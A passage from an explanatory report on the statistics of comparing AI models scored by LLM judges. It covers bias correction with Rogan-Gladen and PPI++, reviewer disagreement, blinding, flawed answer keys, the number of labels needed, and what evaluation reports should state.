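| Judge scores, uncorrected | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −3.8 (−7.0 to −0.7) |
| Rogan-Gladen, Qwen's labels only | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −5.7 (−10.6 to −1.0) |
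| Rogan-Gladen, both models' labels (double) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.8 (−8.6 to +7.2) |
| PPI++, both models' labels | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | −0.8 (−8.3 to +6.0) |
| PPI++, both models' labels (double) | +14.2 (+9.0 to +19.5) | +13.3 (+8.2 to +18.5) | −0.7 (−5.0 to +3.4) | −0.4 (−4.4 to +3.7) |

In biology, both judges scored the better model well below the weaker one, and shared calibration made the error two to three times larger because it divides the measured gap by J. Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers, so its gap of −12.7 points became −12.7 / 0.38, or about −33. An evaluator who followed this procedure would have reported, with a confidence interval far from zero, that the weaker model was better by 33 points.

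Using separate error rates for each model eliminated the wrong result that had looked certain, but it left an interval more than 100 points wide. Mistral Large had a J of only 0.09 on Gemma 3's answers, and dividing by a number that close to zero greatly magnifies small errors in the estimates.

PPI++ identified the better model but estimated the gap at about 14 points instead of 4.8. Fiedler doesn't explain the overshoot, but based on the published figures, it appears to come from the calibration sample. When J is close to zero, the best weight on the judge's scores is also close to zero, so PPI++ relies almost entirely on the labelled questions. Biology had 239 of these, and the error rates in Fiedler's appendix imply that Gemma 3 answered about 193 (81%) correctly and Qwen about 163 (68%). The true gap on the labelled third was therefore nearly 13 points, compared with 4.8 on the other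 two-thirds. Qwen's judge scores were also slightly lower on the test questions than on the labelled ones, which added another point or two to the estimate.

This looks like bad luck in one random draw rather than a bias in the method. Perhaps one in 10 or 20 samples of 239 questions would differ this much from the rest. The two judges' similar results don't confirm each other, because both depend on the same labelled questions. Doubling the labels didn't help, because the extra labels came from the same third of the questions and narrowed the interval around the wrong figure. The overshoot also looks smaller against all 717 biology questions, where the gap was about 7 points.

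In mathematics, the true gap between the two models was only 0.3 points. The raw scores and shared calibration both gave Qwen a statistically significant lead, while PPI++ estimated the gap to be within a point of zero for both judges. Its intervals correctly show that the labels can't separate the models.

Fiedler ran the same test on law and engineering, for a total of eight combinations of subject and judge. The uncorrected interval and the shared-calibration Rogan-Gladen interval each contained the true gap in two of the eight. Rogan-Gladen with both models' labels contained it in all eight, but only because its intervals were 16 to 116 points wide. PPI++ contained it in seven with the smaller number of labels and six with the larger, and all its misses were in biology.

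A better estimator would not fix shared calibration, where one model's labels are used to correct another model's score. Fiedler shows that PPI++ is unbiased in this setting only if its weight is 1/J, which reduces it to the Rogan-Gladen estimator. PPI++ does better because it has labels from the model under test.

### Checking whether the judge treats both models alike

Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model before sharing a calibration sample between them, and calculating a confidence interval for the difference in J. If the interval excludes zero, the evaluator shouldn't share the sample. If it includes zero, sharing may still be unsafe, and Fiedler's results show how often. The table compares this check with one that examines the differences in sensitivity and specificity separately, which Fiedler also reports.

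| Subject and judge | Difference in J (Gemma 3 minus Qwen 2.5) | Does its interval exclude zero? | Does the interval for sensitivity or specificity exclude zero? | Did shared Rogan-Gladen miss the true gap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral Large | −0.29 | Yes | Sensitivity | Yes |
| Biology, Gemma 4 | −0.35 | Yes | Sensitivity | Yes |
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | −0.12 | No | Sensitivity | Yes |
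| Mathematics, Gemma 4 | −0.03 | No | No | Yes |
| Law, Mistral Large | −0.04 | No | No | No |
| Law, Gemma 4 | −0.09 | No | No | Yes |
| Engineering, Mistral Large | −0.10 | No | Specificity | Yes |
| Engineering, Gemma 4 | −0.06 | No | No | No |

Shared calibration missed the true gap in six cases. Checking the difference in J detected the problem in two of them, and checking sensitivity and specificity separately would have detected it in four. In engineering, for example, Mistral Large accepted many more of Gemma 3's wrong answers than Qwen's, and slightly more of Gemma's right answers. These differences partly cancel in J, but both raise Gemma's score. Shared calibration estimated a gap of 20.8 points when the true gap was 1.2.

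Fiedler's formula for the bias shows why J is the wrong thing to compare. If the evaluator corrects model A's score with error rates from model B, the error in A's corrected accuracy is

[t_A × (A's sensitivity − B's sensitivity) − (1 − t_A) × (A's specificity − B's specificity)] / J_B.

Higher sensitivity for A and lower specificity for A both push the result up, whereas in J they pull in opposite directions.

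The check is useless if the two differences cancel exactly. In the earlier example, two models truly at 70% scored 74% and 54%. J was 0.7 for both, so the difference in J would be zero however many labels the evaluator collected. Correcting both scores with B's error rates (a sensitivity of 0.75 and a specificity of 0.95) gives 70% for B, which is right, but 98.6% for A, which widens the gap from 20 points to nearly 29.

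An evaluator should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately. This check would still miss the two cases in the table where neither difference was detectable but shared calibration went wrong. In mathematics with Gemma 4 as the judge, the sensitivities differed by four points. Several hundred labelled questions weren't enough to establish that difference, but it was more than enough to distort a near-tie.

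Each of these checks needs labels from both models, and an evaluator who has those labels can use them directly for PPI++. Fiedler accepts that this cancels part of the labeling that shared calibration saves. The saving comes later, if the judge has proved stable across a set of models and the evaluator then tests similar ones. Even then, the next model may write in a style that the judge treats differently, and the evaluator can't detect this from the old labels.

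## How much manual review is needed, and how must it be done?

The quality of the manual labels limits how good a corrected comparison can be, so an evaluator should check that the reviewers and the answer key are reliable before working out how many answers people need to read.

### When reviewers disagree

Experts who read the same material can reach different verdicts. In *Fidelity Probes for Specification–Code Alignment* (2026), five specialists reviewed 24 findings from an automatic tool that compares old COBOL programs with their specifications. All five reached a verdict on 18 findings, and they were unanimous on six. Two specialists agreed 61% of the time on average. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.13, not far above chance. The specialists disagreed about which features of the old interface a new specification should keep, which more careful reading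 would not have settled. Three reviewers judged a narrower question, whether 19 of the tool's probes were relevant, and agreed 90% of the time, with a kappa of 0.77.

Low agreement between reviewers can mean that the standard for a right answer isn't clear enough. The remedy is to write the standard down, have two people try it on answers from outside the study, and revise it until they mostly agree.

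When reviewers mark answers right or wrong, their disagreement rate also gives a rough estimate of each reviewer's error rate. If two reviewers each misjudge a share e of the answers, and their errors are independent, they disagree on 2e(1 − e) of them. The two annotators in Kamalloo and colleagues' study disagreed on 13.6% of answers, which implies that each misjudged about 7%. If a third person with the same error rate settles the disagreements, about 1.5% of the final labels are wrong. The true share is higher if all three people tend to accept the same fluent but wrong answers.

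The score formula applies to reviewers too. If they are harsher on one model, they create a false gap between the models' scores, and labelling more answers won't remove it.

Whether a result is significant can also depend on a single reviewer. *MARO* (2026) compared question-answering systems for Korean policy reports, with six reviewers scoring the answers of two systems, C and F. Four gave C the higher average for correctness, and two preferred F. The 95% interval for C's lead included zero if any one of the four was left out, but excluded zero if either of the two who preferred F was left out. An evaluator who dropped one of those two as an outlier would have reported a significant win for C. The researchers kept all six because they held that reviewers should not be excluded for their preferences.

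One of the six reviewers read all 100 questions and supplied nearly half of the evidence on most of them. Without that reviewer, C's lead fell to 0.04. The other five each covered a single subject, so it is hard to tell a reviewer's taste from a real difference between the systems on that subject.

When no group of reviewers should be treated as the final authority, an evaluator can recompute the comparison with each set of labels. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that review scientific papers, treats its experts' labels as an alternative view. It classifies by hand the causes of 370 disagreements between the experts and the judge, then recalculates the rankings with the experts' labels. The experts' labels on whether an alleged flaw in a paper was valid shifted the results in favour of human-written reviews, but the best AI system stayed the same.

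### Blinding

A reviewer who knows which model wrote an answer may be swayed by the model's reputation. Removing the names is not always enough, because formatting can also identify a model, for example if one uses bullet points and the other writes long paragraphs. If formatting is not being graded, the evaluator can convert all answers to one plain layout. The evaluator can also shuffle the two models' answers and ask reviewers afterwards to guess which model wrote each one. If they guess much better than chance, the blinding has failed, and the evaluator should check whether their verdicts correlate with their guesses.

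Reviewers should not see the automatic verdict either, since it may sway them. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), researchers planted errors in scientific papers and had a panel of judge models decide whether each of 12 AI systems had found them. One researcher then made the same decisions for one paper without knowing the panel's verdicts or which system had written each review, and agreed with the panel on 127 of 132 decisions, for a kappa of 0.91.

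In all five disagreements, the panel credited a system with finding an error and the researcher did not. With only one annotator, nobody can tell which was wrong. Five disagreements in 132 decisions is a low rate, but each system had at most 12 decisions. If all five had involved the same system, its detection rate would have been about 42 points higher according to the panel than according to the researcher.

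### Wrong answer keys

Most benchmarks come with an answer key, which is itself a set of manual labels, sometimes written in a hurry. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduces the benchmark of the same name (HLE), a set of 2,500 very hard questions from many academic fields, and reports an expert disagreement rate of 15.4%. On a subset of biology, chemistry and health questions, the rate was about 18%, or 25% if a single dissenting expert counted as disagreement.

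FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research tools, ran an outside audit and found a higher error rate. It judged about 29% of the biology and chemistry answers wrong or misleading in light of published research, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The experts who had originally vetted the questions spent only a few minutes on each. The 18%, 25% and 29% figures come from similar questions, and they differ partly because of the rule used for calling an answer wrong.

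For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts check the whole benchmark, with help from AI models that attempted each question eight times. They passed 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Many of the repaired questions had faults only in the written explanation, which doesn't affect scores. The table shows accuracy before and after the repairs, for the full set and for the questions where the problem or the answer had changed.

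| Model | Full set, before (%) | Full set, after (%) | Changed questions, before (%) | Changed questions, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 38.8 | 14.2 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0 | 38.2 | 14.2 | 48.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |
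| Grok 4.1 | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 |

On the full set, the repairs did not change the models' order, except to break a tie, but some models gained more than others. Gemini 3 Pro gained 7.8 points and DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 11.5. Gemini's lead over GPT-5.2 shrank from 7 points to 5. On the changed questions alone, GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first. Judging by the sizes of the gains, these questions were probably about a quarter of the total.

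These figures have some weaknesses. Some of the gains differ by up to about 1 point between the paper's text and its table. Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, although Qwen3-Max gained no more than its rivals. The AI models' attempts also drew attention to answer keys that didn't match the models' answers, so wrong keys that did match were harder to find.

### Partial reviews

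Reading only the outputs that look most likely to contain errors can mislead an evaluator who can't read everything, as the 300-item example shows. The scorer marked A right on 210 items and B on 190, but it wrongly rejected 20 of B's answers on items where it marked only A right. Suppose that, of the 60 items where it marked both models wrong, A was actually right on 12 and B on 2. The true totals are then 222 for A and 212 for B. The table shows what each kind of review would find.

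| Answers that people read | Number read | A's total | B's total | Gap (A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 210 | 190 | +20 |
| A's rejected answers | 90 | 222 | 190 | +32 |
| B's rejected answers | 110 | 210 | 212 | −2 |
| Both models' accepted answers | 400 | 210 | 190 | +20 |
| Both answers, where the marks differ | 160 | 210 | 210 | 0 |
| All answers | 600 | 222 | 212 | +10 |

Regrading one model's failures can only raise that model's score, which was the problem with the review of Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench. Reading accepted answers, however many, can't reveal correct answers that the automatic grader rejected. METR's maintainers mostly read patches that had passed the tests, so only the 31 failed patches in their sample could show whether the tests had rejected good patches.

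Reviewing only the items where the two models' marks differ can miss differences between the models, even though McNemar's test uses only those items. The scorer may have marked both models wrong on an item that one of them got right, and correcting that mark creates a new difference. Here, reviewing only the items with different marks turns a 10-item lead into a tie.

Selective review can also miss errors in an answer key. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of how well models reason about statistics, reviewed only the multiple-choice questions that at most one model had answered correctly. The review found two wrong keys, both in a high-school exam with 25 such questions. It would have missed any wrong key that two or more models matched. Such keys also distort a comparison the most, because they reward some models for a mistake and penalise others for being right.

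An evaluator can validly concentrate on the suspicious items by sampling every group and weighting the results. They could read both answers to all 80 items where the marks differ and to a random quarter of the other 220, then count each item in that quarter four times. This means reading 270 answers instead of 600. The weighting makes the estimate right on average, but it also magnifies sampling error. For the 60 shared failures, a random 15 would give an estimate of 10 items in A's favour with a 95% margin of about 12 either way, so a quarter is too few here.

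### Drawing the sample

The simplest valid design is to label both models' answers to a random sample of items. Arawjo stresses that the sampling must be coupled, meaning that any item labelled for one model must also be labelled for the other. If a truly random sample is impossible, Arawjo's simulations suggest that paired tests are least affected, and the evaluator should disclose that the sample wasn't random. Giving both answers to the same reviewer, or assigning reviewers at random, helps prevent a harsh reviewer from ending up with most of one model's answers.

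Arawjo compares tuning the judge on the labelled items to p-hacking, and counts even glancing at a few disagreements and then adjusting the prompt as tuning. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has a similar rule for tuning the prompts of the model under test. It suggests setting aside 2 to 5 items for exploration, then using 70–80% of the rest for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation.

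On a benchmark of 1,000 items, that would leave 200 to 300 for the comparison, which is enough to detect only large gaps between the models. The Network notes that the absolute size of each set matters more than the percentages, and an evaluator comparing two models should decide the size of the final set first.

### How many items to label

The number of labels depends on the smallest gap that the evaluator wants to detect and on how often the models differ. Let D be the share of items that exactly one of the models gets right, and let δ be the true gap. For 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, the number of labelled items is about

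n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (D − δ²) / δ².

The 0.84 provides the 80% power.

| True gap (points) | Models differ on 10% of items | On 25% | On 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70 | 190 | 310 |
| 5 | 310 | 780 | 1,250 |
| 3 | 860 | 2,170 | 3,480 |
| 2 | 1,950 | 4,900 | 7,840 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many items. If the models differ on a quarter of the items, detecting a 5-point gap takes about 780 items, or 1,560 answers. At five minutes an answer, that is 130 hours of reading. A 2-point gap takes about 4,900 items, nearly the whole MATH test set, and more than 800 hours. With 200 labelled items, the evaluator has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 10 points.

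Labelling both models on the same items reduces the number of labels needed. Gao and colleagues compared this paired design with an unpaired one, in which each system translates different sentences, on six sets of translation ratings. With human ratings alone, the unpaired design increased the variance by an average of 16% in the set where pairing mattered least (English to Chinese, 2023) and 181% in the set where it mattered most (English to Russian, 2022). In the second case, an unpaired study would need 2.8 times as many labels for the same precision. With PPI, the increases were 11% and 167%. The paired design was better for at least 92% of the combinations of systems and metrics in every set.

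### What the automatic scores add

PPI makes a sample of labels behave like a larger one. Arawjo gives a formula for the effective sample size:

N_eff = N_lab / [1 − ρ²(1 − N_lab/N)],

where N_lab is the number of labelled items, N is the total number of items, and ρ² is the squared correlation between the judge's scores and the reviewers'. If the evaluator labels 200 of 2,000 items and ρ² is 0.4, the result is 200 / (1 − 0.4 × 0.9) ≈ 310. The judge's scores on the other 1,800 items are therefore worth about 110 labels.

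For a paired comparison, ρ should be the correlation between the differences h and d, not between the scores for single answers. The correlation between differences can be much lower. The judge and the reviewers agree on single answers partly because both give lower scores on hard questions, and subtracting one model's score from the other's removes that part of the agreement. In the earlier example with 200 labelled items, the judge's correlation on the differences was 0.4, so ρ² was 0.16 and the 200 labels gave about as much precision as 230 would without the judge.

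On a 2,000-item benchmark with ρ² at 0.4, the evaluator needs about 555 labels to get the equivalent of 780. No judge can help establish a 2-point lead on this benchmark, because that takes 4,900 labels, and even labeling all 2,000 items would fall far short.

Gao and colleagues rate automatic metrics by the Prediction-Powered Saving Ratio, which is the squared correlation between the metric's differences and the reviewers' differences, averaged over all pairs of systems. A ratio of 0.4 means that an evaluator who uses the metric with PPI needs about 40% fewer labelled segments on average. This rating ranked metrics quite differently from the usual ones, which measure how well a metric's overall ranking of systems matches people's. It also separated metrics better, with significant differences between 500 of the 595 pairs of metrics on the 2023 Japanese-to-English data, compared with 389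 for the ordinary correlation of system averages.

Even a good metric needs correction. When Gao and colleagues used an LLM-based metric called GEMBA without human labels, its 95% intervals contained the true gap only about 30% of the time. With prediction-powered inference (PPI), which uses human labels to correct the metric, the intervals contained the gap nearly 95% of the time and were narrower than those from the labels alone. All of this evidence comes from machine translation, and the calculations don't account for disagreement between annotators.

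Arawjo's simulations with evalstats lead to some rules of thumb:

| Quantity | Recommendation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Labels per model | At least 30, never below 15 | PPI is unreliable with very few labels |
| ρ² of 0.4 or more (kappa about 0.6) | Worth using the judge | Labels count for about 1.5 times as many |
| ρ² of about 0.6 | A clear gain | Labels count for about 2.3 times as many |
| ρ² below 0.2 (kappa about 0.43) | Use the labels alone, or improve the judge | Almost no gain |

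Thirty labels are the minimum for a valid calculation, but they leave a wide margin of error. If the models differ on a quarter of the items, the margin is about 18 points either way, or 14 with a large benchmark and a judge whose ρ² is 0.4. Gao and colleagues also found that the ordinary PPI test can give too many false positives when there are few labels. Their permutation test avoids this but has somewhat less power.

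If the judge agrees with every manual label in a small sample, PPI treats it as perfect, although a judge with no errors in 30 answers could still be wrong on up to about 10% of answers overall. Arawjo suggests adding two invented items for each model, one for each direction of judge error, and disclosing that they are invented.

### Several models at once

Eight models make 28 pairs. If every pair gets its own test at the 5% level, at least one false positive is likely, and the chance would be 76% if the tests were independent. Dividing the 5% threshold by 28 controls this but raises the number of items needed to detect a 5-point gap from 780 to about 1,560. The evaluator can reduce that number by choosing beforehand which pairs to test, such as each challenger against the current model. Each label can be reused across pairs, so eight models need eight labels per item, not 56.

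Arawjo recommends corrections that are less strict than dividing by 28, since comparisons that share a model are related. evalstats also groups models that the data can't separate, which reflects the evidence better than ranking them from first to eighth. One of Arawjo's demonstrations compares eight prompts on 20 items each, with known right answers. In repeated draws, a developer who picked the highest-scoring prompt would have missed the best one 43% of the time. The corrected intervals rarely showed any difference with 20 items, but with 80 they ruled out the worst prompt in 97% of draws.

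### Testing whether two models are equally good

Sometimes the question is whether a cheaper model is as good as the current one. A non-significant difference doesn't answer it, because a small sample gives non-significant results for almost any pair. The evaluator should choose a margin in advance, say 5 points, and conclude that the models are equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap lies within that margin on both sides. (Using a 90% interval keeps the chance of wrongly declaring equivalence at 5%.)

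After the full manual review in the original 300-item example, the models were tied, each doing better on 30 items. The 90% interval for the difference between them extends about 4 points either side of zero, so the data support equivalence within 5 points but not within 3. If two models are equally good overall but differ on a quarter of the items, it takes about 860 labelled items to show with 80% power that they are within 5 points of each other, and about 2,400 to show that they are within 3. A company like Verint, which only needs to know that the replacement is not worse than the old model by more than the margin, can use one side of the interval, which takes about 620 items for a 5-point margin.

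### When to repair the scorer

If reviewers find that many errors have one cause, such as a scoring script that can't read boxed answers or a wrong answer key, the evaluator should fix it and rescore every model, as Hugging Face did with its leaderboard. The fix applies to every item, so it can remove a bias that a sample of 200 labels can only estimate. When the errors have no common cause that code can fix, as with a judge that favours a certain style, prediction-powered inference (PPI) is better.

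Repairs to the scorer can favour one model. Someone who reads only B's failures will write rules that accept B's formats, so the evaluator should look for patterns in every model's rejected and accepted answers. Fiedler notes that the evaluator can run a new judge on the answers already labelled, because the labels describe the answers and not the judge. But to measure how well a repair worked, the evaluator needs a fresh random sample, not the answers that guided the repair.

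### What a report should state

Few papers report basic uncertainty. Arawjo cites a survey in which only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers included any statistics. Official guidance is recent. The US institute NIST asked for comments by 31 March 2026 on a draft guide, AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and the International Network based its July 2026 guidance partly on that draft. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, focuses on reporting. The table combines its advice with checklists by Fiedler and Arawjo.

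| What to state | Recommended by |
|---|---|
| What the comparison is for, and what counts as a right answer | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada |
| Model versions, settings and prompts | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada |
| The scoring method, including a judge's exact version and prompt | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, Arawjo |
| How many answers people labelled, from which models, and how the evaluator chose them | Arawjo, Fiedler |
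| Who the reviewers were, how often they agreed and how they settled disagreements | Arawjo |
| The scorer's sensitivity and specificity, with intervals | Fiedler |
| Whether the gap is corrected, by which method, and its confidence interval | Fiedler, Arawjo |
| The evaluator's ties to the companies whose models it tested | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada |

The Network tells evaluators to validate a judge against people on a representative sample, and the Canadian department tells them to disclose how far people audited the scores. An evaluator could follow both official documents by reporting a single agreement rate for all models together, but that rate can hide errors that favour one model. A comparison report should therefore give the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately for each model, and state whether the reviewers knew which model they were grading.

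The Canadian department also asks for a confidence interval around almost every score. In its example, two models score 83 and 87 out of 100, but their intervals overlap, so there may be no statistical reason to call one better. This reasoning is sound for two published scores with no further data, but overlap is a poor test when both models answered the same items. In the 300-item example, A's interval runs from about 65% to 75% and B's from 58% to 69%. These intervals overlap, yet the paired test gives a p-value of 0.025. A report should therefore give a confidence interval for the difference between the two scores.

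For the earlier example with 2,000 judged items, such a report might read: "A led by 14 points in the judge's scores. Reviewers who did not know which model had written each answer labelled both models' answers to another 200 randomly chosen items. After correction with PPI, A's lead is 1 point, with a 95% interval from −7 to +9."
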